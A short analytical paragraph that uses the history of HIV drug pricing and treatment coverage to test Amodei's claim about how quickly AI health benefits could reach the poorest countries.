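HIV treatment may be the best evidence for Amodei's claim. Combination drugs arrived in 1996 at more than $10,000 a year. Generic manufacturers, activists and donors brought the price below $100, and by 2024 about three quarters of people living with HIV were on treatment. But treatment didn't reach half of people with HIV until about 2016, roughly 20 years after the drugs arrived. AI's health benefits would have to spread at least twice as fast for half of them to reach the poorest countries in five to ten years.
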